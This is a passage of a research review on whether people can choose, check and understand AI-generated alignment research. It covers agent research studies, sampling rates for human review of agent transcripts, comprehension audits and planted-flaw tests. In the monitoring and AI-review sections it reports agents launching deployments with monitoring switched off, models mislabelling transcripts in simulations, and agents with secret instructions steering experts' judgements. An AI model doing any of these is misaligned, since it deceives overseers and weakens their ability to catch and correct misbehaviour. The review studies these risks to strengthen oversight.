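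Models were also worse at telling whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. In the deception project, skipping these repeats could mean mistaking a lucky run for a better training method.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions they classified. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so a lack of invention doesn't distinguish models from people on tasks like these.

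### A whole project

A researcher can take many sensible steps and still end up with a bad project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

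The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving 2 out of 6 to the one on personas and 1 out of 6 to the one on tables.

People had chosen the questions, so the agents' failures were in later choices. They started well, with hypotheses much like the ones the authors had first considered, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too quickly. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The agent studying tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of trying something new it wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this inference "a huge leap".

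The agents also made poor use of criticism. They could consult a reviewing model, which rejected every draft and raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave minor complaints about as much weight as fatal ones. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, noted that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both exceeded the page limit they had been told to respect.

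Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewing model was discerning or would have rejected anything. Their results therefore don't establish that models can already recognise bad research and only need to learn how to respond to it.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software and saw most of the same faults. This agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea at scale.

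Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had spent months on their own approaches, which may have made them less sympathetic to other approaches. Africa had already forecast that judgement would remain a human strength. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which they acknowledge as a possible bias. The instructions required a paper, so an agent with no good result couldn't just report failure. But more time probably wouldn't have made either project succeed, because the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the agents hadn't used the resources they had.

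Late in the two main runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents an extra day and asked for clearer writing, but nobody guided the research itself. Someone who noticed that an agent had abandoned its best idea after one weak test could have sent it back to that idea with a few minutes' work. For now, catching and correcting such decisions may be one of the most valuable things a research manager can do.

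### The better of two proposals

TASTE tests whether models can tell which of two alignment proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer a question that might have prompted each proposal, such as why defences that do well in tests fail against new attacks after release. The model then wrote 135 new proposals for 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

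The researchers often disagreed about which of two proposals they preferred. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of the other pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

The recorded discussions suggest why the combination worked. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes, so a researcher's confidence probably means more after a discussion than before it. Other disagreements are harder to resolve. In 23%, the researchers differed on what they expected to happen, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty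 and practicality differently.

Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, but they often had to combine scores from two different people to get this figure. On the 50 pairs where they could use one other researcher's scores for both proposals, agreement was 83%. The filtering makes the labels more reliable but also removes the close calls that a research lead has to make.

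The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and almost all the others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the benchmark gives little evidence about which models are better.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If both figures come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered its question more directly, despite instructions not to concentrate on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. At least part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from a bias that developers can correct, although 17 points is only about three pairs.

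Models did better in *IdeaScientist* (2026), in which two experts scored 50 proposals from nine AI systems. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56, and the best three AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. Because averaging removes some of the noise in individual scores, a third expert of the same quality should correlate with that average at about 0.63. The best models were therefore slightly behind an expert, but much closer than in TASTE. One possible reason is that the proposals from nine systems differed more obviously in quality than those in TASTE, which were all written by the same model.

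Agents may also have to choose among their own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. Working from one paper at a time, each model proposed five small experiments, predicted their results and ranked them. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, so that the rankings could be checked against the results.

In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment that three AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model had written down first did about as well. Models often ranked their ideas in roughly the order they had thought of them, starting with the obvious ones. Only about 5% of the experiments opened a new direction, and 44% matched follow-ups that models could list after reading the paper alone. Kanke did not compare the models with people, who might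 do the same.

### What experts' agreement can show

A model that matches experts' preferences has good judgement only if the experts do. Suppose most alignment researchers overrate a fashionable technique, so they pick the better proposal in only 75 of 100 pairs. A model with perfect judgement would match their labels 75% of the time, while a model that had learned their bias could match them 100% of the time. The researchers' 77% agreement with each other doesn't show that their judgement is good either, because people can agree on something that is wrong.

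Expert error is unlikely to explain the models' low scores, though. If Fable 5's judgement were perfect, its 60% score would mean the labels were wrong in four pairs out of ten. Some faults are also visible without expert labels. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave by up to 25 percentage points, although the order has no bearing on which is better.

Researchers can judge ideas by running the experiments instead of relying on expert opinion, and this can change the verdict. In work that Kanke cites, experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

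*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models of the time, without special training, did no better than guessing at which of two research ideas would work better. The paper predicted that models could learn the skill from papers and past results, and later work supports this. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), smaller models trained on past comparisons matched or beat leading ones.

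Records of past experiments seem to help models predict results and choose experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records from nine research settings. Giving models knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the results by 0.27. When the models chose which experiments to run within a fixed limit, this knowledge increased the best improvement they found by 15.8%. Adding it could help more than switching to another model. AI companies hold far more of these records than anyone else, so their agents may be the first to develop this kind of judgement.

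Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their own study. The best models closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by around October 2030.

These predictions cover which experiment will score well, but not which one matters. In Anthropic's April experiment, a perfect forecaster of the score would have recommended the agents' highest-scoring methods, yet the one that the researchers tried in a production system brought almost no improvement. Better prediction would make Leike's plan to compensate for weak taste with many trials more efficient, because agents could skip experiments that were likely to fail, but someone would still have to choose how to score the experiments.

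### A field's agenda

No published test appears to show whether AI systems can choose a good research agenda for a field. The closest studies test whether models can predict what researchers will do next.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the study compared with papers people published in 2026. For each paper, a model checked whether any similar proposal shared its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan, and rare matches counted for more. Even human papers scored only about 10% to 14% when compared with one another, and the agents reached only 18% of that level on average.

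Zhong and colleagues found that agents matched the topics and general methods researchers went on to pursue much more often than they matched the specific approaches. That may be because a popular topic is easy to see in the previous year's papers. Larger groups of agents and more information about the field did little to close the gap.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether proposals that match no human paper are opportunities everyone else has missed. Experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and they rated the unmatched proposals worst, particularly on their chance of success. This suggests that most of them were weaker, although experts might also undervalue ideas that their field has ignored.

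Forecasts of what researchers will study can look better than they are when they are broad. For example, a forecast that researchers will study better ways to detect deception would come true in almost any year. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models suggest up to five ideas for a research community and checked them against later papers. The older Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but they also made broader forecasts, and Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the advantage came from that.

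Even a precise forecast of this kind only shows that a model can predict where the field is going. If alignment researchers spent 2027 on a dead end, a model would score higher for having predicted that dead end than for having recommended something better.

Testing whether AI systems can choose research directions would require forecasts of which directions will succeed, with the criteria fixed in advance. For example, an agent might predict that by the end of 2028, training models not to falsely report finishing a task will also reduce concealment in models never trained against concealment. Funders would have to support some directions that the agents or the human experts had ranked low, preferably chosen at random. Otherwise, popular directions would produce more results because more people worked on them. The people judging the results shouldn't know who recommended each direction.

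Such a test would be expensive. If experts' directions succeeded 30% of the time and agents' directions 20%, a study would need about 290 directions from each group to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. At $500,000 each, those 580 directions would cost $290 million, well above the $160 million that Coefficient Giving awarded to Resolution. Testing models on past research directions would cost much less, but researchers would first have to agree on which of those directions had succeeded. For alignment, they would also have to guess whether some had succeeded, because some of that work is meant for models that nobody has built yet.

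Companies don't seem to have a track record of letting agents choose research directions either. Kanke cites a METR assessment covering February and March 2026 that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Kanke suggests a cheaper study in which agents and people each receive the same fixed budget, divide it among their own small experiments, and can change their plans after the first results. This would test how well they choose between proposals when funding some experiments means giving up others, but not whether they can set an agenda.

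## Whether people can keep up with reviewing the results

People who choose the research directions also have to deal with what the agents send back. Someone has to check whether code changes work and are safe to add, and search records of the agents' conduct for cheating, sabotage or attempts to get around controls. Someone also has to judge whether the findings are true and whether they matter. Most of the available figures concern code and conduct, because software records both automatically. Alignment research depends at least as much on judging findings, for which there is much less evidence.

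### Checking code

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before it is merged into the main version. The software records each step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers met the goal in about ten months. By then they were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

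The company made up most of the difference with automated review. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end, so the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, about 39% at first and 21% later, and they approved about half without comment throughout. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it looks as though each person could do only a fixed amount of careful reviewing and most of the extra code was not carefully reviewed.

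Quality didn't visibly suffer, as the share of changes that developers had to undo held steady or fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against slower damage. This measure is limited because someone has to notice a problem before undoing a change, and fewer people were looking for faults. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit developers' spending on it, so other companies may have seen smaller effects.

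In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield studied software closer to AI research. They analysed open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

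People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, much as in 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI involvement, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors. The clearest fall was among 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, probably with automated tools. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by spring 2026, although the fall was smaller in projects that were active throughout.

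The number of comments fell much more than the number of reviews. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate was 36% of that for code with detectable AI involvement and 46% for other code. Over the same period, a typical regular contributor's quarterly code submissions grew from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. At these rates, that person's code would have drawn about 25 comments a quarter in early 2024 and between 25 and 32 by June 2026. This calculation is rough because it applies a rate from reviewed code to all submitted code. But it agrees with what happened at He and colleagues' company, where people did about as much careful reviewing as before but spread it over far more code.

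The comparison between AI and non-AI code is less reliable, because many tools leave no trace. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI in only 17% of pull requests by the end, and they treat this as a minimum. The results also depend heavily on which projects are studied. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, whereas people reviewed 60% to 80% of such changes in the projects Bodkin and colleagues studied.

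None of these studies covers the private code of the leading AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." In alignment research, unread code is a particular risk when it runs experiments, because a fault may simply produce a better score, with no customers to complain about it as they would about a fault in a shopping website.

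### Checking conduct

To check the conduct of Anthropic's agents, people read an estimated one in every one to two million transcripts, or 0.00005% to 0.0001%. This estimate combines several numbers that Anthropic published. The company says its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, from which Pistillo and colleagues infer that its agents produce between 50 and 100 million a week. After more automated filtering and summarising, people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' coding sessions go forward for review.

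These estimates are rough. Anthropic rounded its figures, and they cover only its most-used internal platform. They also leave out researchers who read their own agents' transcripts during a project.

Even when people read this small a share of the transcripts, they may see most of the serious misbehaviour if the filters work well. Suppose agents produce 75 million transcripts a week, and 40 of them contain serious misbehaviour. The monitors flag 100,000 transcripts, including 36 of the 40, and the next filter picks 50 of the flagged transcripts for people to read. If that filter works perfectly, the 50 will include all 36, and people will see 90% of the serious misbehaviour. If it picks at random, they will see a case of serious misbehaviour about once a year.

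Reading more transcripts wouldn't help much without a filter. If people read 50,000 of the 75 million transcripts at random each week, a thousand times as many as now, they would find a real case about every nine months. So the quality of review depends mostly on the steps that remove 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts before a person reads the rest.

Nobody can yet tell how well those steps work. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not test its summarising and human review extensively, and OpenAI has not yet set standards for how reliable its human reviewers should be. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at both companies by inserting bad behaviour into real agent transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues, who work there, know of no published test of the people who review transcripts after the monitors. Ordinary records don't show how well the steps work either, because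 a harmful transcript that the filter wrongly discards looks the same in them as a harmless one that it rightly discards.

Some activity may never reach the filter. OpenAI has reported that its agents launched deployments with monitoring switched off, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring.

Review can also be accurate but late. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the run. The slow part was deciding or acting. Pistillo and colleagues worry more about a surge in flags. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people could still read only 50 transcripts a week, they would need nearly two years to clear them. That assumes a person must read every flagged transcript, which is far from how the system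 works now. In a real emergency, though, many more of the flags would be genuine, so the filter would have to either pass on more transcripts than people could read or hold back some that they needed to see.

### Judging findings

An agent can behave well and still reach a false conclusion, so figures on how agents behave are of little use in judging whether people can keep up with reviewing findings. Figures on code are slightly more useful, since a bug can invalidate a result. But a reviewer who approves every line of code in an honesty experiment may never ask whether the test measures honesty.

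Whether people can keep up depends on more than how much agents write. Pistillo and colleagues describe OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open problem about how fluids move. About 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and generated text that would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read. Nobody has to read it all, because the result is a proof that a computer can check. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that is a much smaller job. But alignment has few results that a computer can check this way.

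Suppose five researchers have agents that finish 60 studies a week, and that checking one study properly takes a researcher ten hours of reading the code behind the main result, going through some of the transcripts and trying one variation. If each researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on this, the team can check ten of the 60 studies, or one in six.

That may be enough if only eight of the 60 affect the safety assessment, since the team can then check all eight and have time left over. The same reasoning makes a low reading rate acceptable for conduct, but it is harder to apply to findings. A monitor can search for an agent that edits its own grading program, but a false finding often has no sign to search for. To pick the right eight, the researchers also have to know whether any of the other 52 supplied a measure, a dataset or an assumption that those eight rely on.

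The ten hours are also a guess, and the actual time would depend heavily on who is checking. The researchers who rejected two agent-written papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same questions. A reviewer new to a question would need longer to find the same faults, or would miss them.

More time might not be enough if the agent also advises the reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin on how agents influence experts' research judgements. In 86% of cases, people chose the option that their agent had secret instructions to favour. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear. But the result is a reason to worry whenever the agent that did the work also writes the summary people use to judge it.

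Judging importance is even harder. For the TASTE benchmark, experienced researchers separately scored the same alignment proposals, and they agreed on which of two was better only slightly more often than chance. Adding a reviewer may therefore not bring the team closer to an answer.

### Making researchers explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues want to test how well people understand the work they are responsible for, as well as inspect what their agents produced. In a comprehension audit, auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the team. They then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of about 90 minutes, much like a doctoral oral exam. The team can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. No one has to know everything, but each important part needs someone in the room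 who can explain it.

One of their two fictional examples shows what an audit might catch. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically sends the best one to other teams. An auditor asks what happens when a run stops early, and the team's leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague checks the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that crashed could have won, and nobody knows whether one did. Everything had looked healthy until then because colleagues had reviewed every change and the automatic tests had passed.

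Under the proposal, a failed audit pauses any release that depends on the work. The team can't release more models until it has found out what happened, corrected the program and shown that it understands the program. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw what it released.

Auditors can find out that people no longer understand the work by examining a sample of projects. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance, so they would have to look for warning signs, such as a sudden fall in review comments.

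Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. Each audit would take about 45 hours of the auditors' time and 7 hours of the company's, or roughly 1,000 and 150 hours in total. The auditors would need to be drawn from the small number of experts in the field.

That estimate leaves out the larger burden of preparing for audits. Researchers have to understand work that they might otherwise have approved after a glance, so someone who runs ten projects at once might have to cut back to six. This is the purpose of the audits but also the main objection to them, because a company that adopts them will move more slowly than competitors that don't. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies have their own reasons not to lose track of what they are building, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to take in outside evaluators. But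 neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. Self-interest is probably enough to make a company prevent serious confusion about its products, but less likely to make it prevent gaps in understanding that never cause it visible harm. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a rule binding all the competitors would be the strongest answer.

The audits have another weakness for alignment research. They require thorough knowledge of a project's design, code and process, but only "familiarity" with its findings and the analysis behind them, and they don't fail a team for poor scientific judgement. In the second fictional example, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. She can't justify leaving out the first, but she passes because she understands what she did and sees the problem when the auditor raises it. By the same standard, the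 team that cut false completion reports from 29% to 4% would pass if it could explain its tasks, training and grading, even if its model had only learned to recognise the tasks. Someone would still have to judge the findings, though audits would help people stay able to do so.

No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

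### Planting flaws on purpose

Audits measure understanding. To measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies insert known flaws into agents' work, such as a change that opens a hidden way into a program, and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. If monitors catch 90% of the flaws and pass them on, and people recognise 80% of those, the whole system catches 72% and misses 28%, which neither figure alone would show.

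American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport security staff see fake weapons in their X-ray images, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents the examiners know but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues would also test authorization by mixing flawed proposals in with the real ones that executives receive and counting how many of the flawed ones they reject.

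Planting flawed transcripts among all of Anthropic's transcripts would test the whole system, but any that the filters discarded would provide no information about the readers. To measure how often the readers miss flaws, the company would have to put flawed transcripts directly into the 50 they read each week. If readers miss 20% of them, the company would need about 60 to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. At five a week, a tenth of the present reading, the test would last 12 weeks.

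Testing reviewers with planted problems takes fairly little work when the problems are in an agent's conduct. It takes much more when they are in findings, because the tester has to produce a complete study with a convincing mistake in it and then make sure that nobody builds on it. The results would probably also overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Testers can also plant only mistakes they can think of, while agents may make ones that no person would expect. A low miss rate would therefore be only mildly reassuring, though a high one would be clear evidence of a problem.

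### Using AI to review AI

AI reviewers are the only remedy that companies already use on a large scale. They can read everything, don't get tired, and cost little compared with an expert's time. At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewers went from reviewing a fifth of the changes to most of them in little more than a year.

Their main weakness is that they may share blind spots with the agents they check. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic, METR and the research institute RAND on this risk. Suppose the agent in the deception project builds every impossible task around two contradictory tests, because impossible tasks in its training data usually work that way. A reviewer trained on similar data may find this just as natural and approve it. Even a second reviewer from another company may not help much, because the studies of AI judges found that leading models tend to make the same errors.

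An AI reviewer might also mislead people deliberately. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, describe simulations in which leading models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards. The researchers designed these scenarios, and they were not cases from ordinary work, but companies do ask their monitors to label transcripts before a person sees anything.

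AI review might be safer if it only supplemented human review, but at He and colleagues' company it partly replaced human review. Software can also make human reviewers worse. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have assumed that unmarked areas had no cancer. A result from six people reading mammograms is weak evidence about alignment researchers, but companies could easily test their own reviewers by planting flaws in research and comparing how many the reviewers find with and without AI help.

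### Repeating the study

A reviewer can also check a result by having someone else redo the work. This used to take too much effort to do often, but agents have made it much easier. Anthropic reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024, and that 15 months later they had practically mastered the benchmark that measures this.

How much a repetition shows depends on what changes between the two studies. In the deception project, an agent could rerun the original code and get 4% again. That would rule out a typing error in the report and perhaps a lucky run, but any bug in the code would still be there. A second agent could write new code from the description of the method, which would probably expose a mistake like the one that let crashed runs win, but it would still use the same impossible tasks. A third could start with only the question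 of whether training on admissions of failure reduces false reports, and build its own tasks. If it found that false reports fell only to 20%, the team would learn that the first result depended on the choice of tasks.

The last kind of repetition costs about as much as the original study, or more if the agent has to build everything from scratch. For a small experiment, that may be a few thousand dollars, which is less than the cost of several days of an expert's time. For a result about a company's largest model, it could require a second training run, which would be hard to fund.

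Matching results are less convincing when copies of one model do both studies, because it is hard to make those studies independent. A match would be more convincing if a different company's model, or a person, designed the second study. A different kind of measurement would also help. For example, Anthropic's weak-to-strong researchers tried one of their agents' methods in a production system.

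## The skills the job requires and how people acquire them

The projects described so far show which skills a researcher needs to direct agents well.

### What the work demands

A person who directs AI-generated alignment research has to turn a worry into a question that an experiment can answer. Africa gives the example of a model's "persona", the character it seems to adopt, which researchers could define in several ways. If a persona is a cluster in the model's internal states, she should check whether the states from similar conversations group together. If it is a pattern the model settles into, she should push the model out of character and see whether it returns. An agent can run either experiment, but the two experiments answer different questions.

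The job also requires building measures that are hard to game, which means thinking of the easiest way to get a good score without solving the problem. Suppose a team scores a model only on how rarely it falsely reports success. A model that always answers "I'm not sure whether this works" gets a perfect score. If the team adds 100 tasks that are possible and counts how often the model correctly reports success on them, a model that always gives that answer scores zero on the new tasks.

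Some results should worry a reviewer because they are too good. Suppose a grading program wrongly marks 3% of honest reports as false. Even a perfectly honest model would appear to make about 15 false reports in 500 tasks. If an agent finds a training method that brings the number to zero, something is probably wrong with the measurement. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance of seeing none is about one in four million. The reviewer can only notice this if she knows how often the grader is wrong, which she learns by reading transcripts.

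When several results agree, a reviewer has to work out how much each one adds. Suppose a model passes an honesty test, and a probe of its internal states finds no sign of deception either. If the team trained the probe on transcripts from the same test, the probe adds little, because a model that behaves differently elsewhere could pass both. The reviewer would learn more from transcripts of ordinary use.

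She also has to divide up the computing budget. Africa's impression is that Anthropic favours ten experiments on weak models over one expensive experiment on a strong one. That makes sense for finding out which examples of admitted failure work best in training, but less so for finding out whether the training teaches a model to behave well only during tests. A weak model may be unable to recognise a test, so all ten experiments could miss the problem.

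Finally, she has to know when to stop. Suppose a probe fails to detect false completion reports. Before dropping the idea, she could check that the probe can detect something easy, such as whether the model is writing in English or French. If it can't, the probe is broken and the idea is still untested. If it can, and a few sensible variants still miss the false reports, she should probably move on. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested often stopped too early.

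New researchers used to be useful for years without most of these skills, by writing code and running experiments for someone else. Africa now advises his team not to hire mainly for that work. He suggests hiring people who can build tools for agents, people who are unusually good at getting work out of Claude, and possibly people with management experience.

### How much expertise helps in directing an agent

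No published study seems to measure how much these skills improve alignment research done by agents. The nearest large study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts, listed the decisions in each session, and attributed each to the person or to itself. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

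Claude also rated each person's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to check, and whether they corrected it more often than it corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a Python script has to enforce.

A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the person had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices achieved this in 15% of sessions, while people at intermediate level or above did so in 28% to 33%. When sessions ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success in 4% of them, compared with 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of these troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for people at other levels.

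Training as a programmer mattered less than one might expect. In sessions that produced code, managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that experience managing people may help someone direct an agent, which would support Africa's idea about whom to hire. But managers may be more likely to tell Claude that it has done what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

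The study is about coding, and it is correlational. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, but experts may still have picked tasks they knew would work. Claude also rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly could have made the person look more expert than they were.

Even so, the small gap between intermediate and expert users is some evidence against the view that directing agents takes rare taste. If the gap were also small in alignment research, companies could fill the job with competent researchers instead of competing for a few outstanding ones.

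This may not be true of alignment, for two reasons. First, the study defines success as getting what one set out to get. A researcher who asked for the overall rate of false reports, when she needed the rate among models that knew they had failed, would count as a success as soon as the code ran. Second, a typical session has only about four exchanges, and small differences in accuracy add up over a long project. If a project depends on ten decisions in a row, someone who gets each one right 90% of the time completes it without a mistake 35% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who gets each one right 95% of the time.

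The study therefore provides decent evidence that competence is enough to get an agent to complete a well-defined task, but almost no evidence about who should define the task. Employers might also struggle to identify people with rare taste, because experienced researchers often disagreed about the proposals in TASTE.

### Losing the apprenticeship

Researchers have mostly learned these skills by doing the work that agents now do. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a senior scientist asks a junior colleague to run a set of simulations and interpret the results. The junior colleague gradually learns which results deserve a second look. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that other routine tasks, including reading papers, inspecting data and drafting manuscripts, also teach judgement. In the deception project, a junior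 researcher who wrote the impossible tasks by hand would soon notice that they were all impossible for the same reason, but she might never find out if she received a finished study from an agent.

Senior researchers now have less reason to give students short experiments to run. Willison (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to explore a new idea by building something himself or asking a student to run a short experiment. Claude Code now gives him a first answer with almost no human effort. This saves the student time but also takes away practice. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that research taste is hard to teach, and asks where future experts who oversee AI scientists will come from.

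In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. Both did the research at Anthropic, Shen as a fellow. They recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

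The people who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives 17, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), which means a randomly chosen person who had worked without AI would outscore a randomly chosen person who had used it about 70% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

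The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is probably the tested skill closest to review. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. The four people who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

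The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a pilot with 20 people, it was 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice as large as in the main experiment. Everyone in the main experiment took the quiz immediately after working as fast as they could, so the results don't show what they would have known a month later. Knowing how a software library works is very different from knowing which experiment to run next. But the experiment does show that people can finish a task without learning what they would need to know to check it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to make this worse, because people have to think less about what to ask an agent than about what to ask a chat assistant, but they didn't test that.

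Experienced people can also lose track of their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

### Learning from many more projects

Agents could also help beginners learn faster by letting them test more of their ideas. A beginner whose experiments each take three months sees four results a year, but if agents can run two experiments a week, she sees about 100. Provided she writes down what she expects each time, she can check each result to see whether she was wrong.

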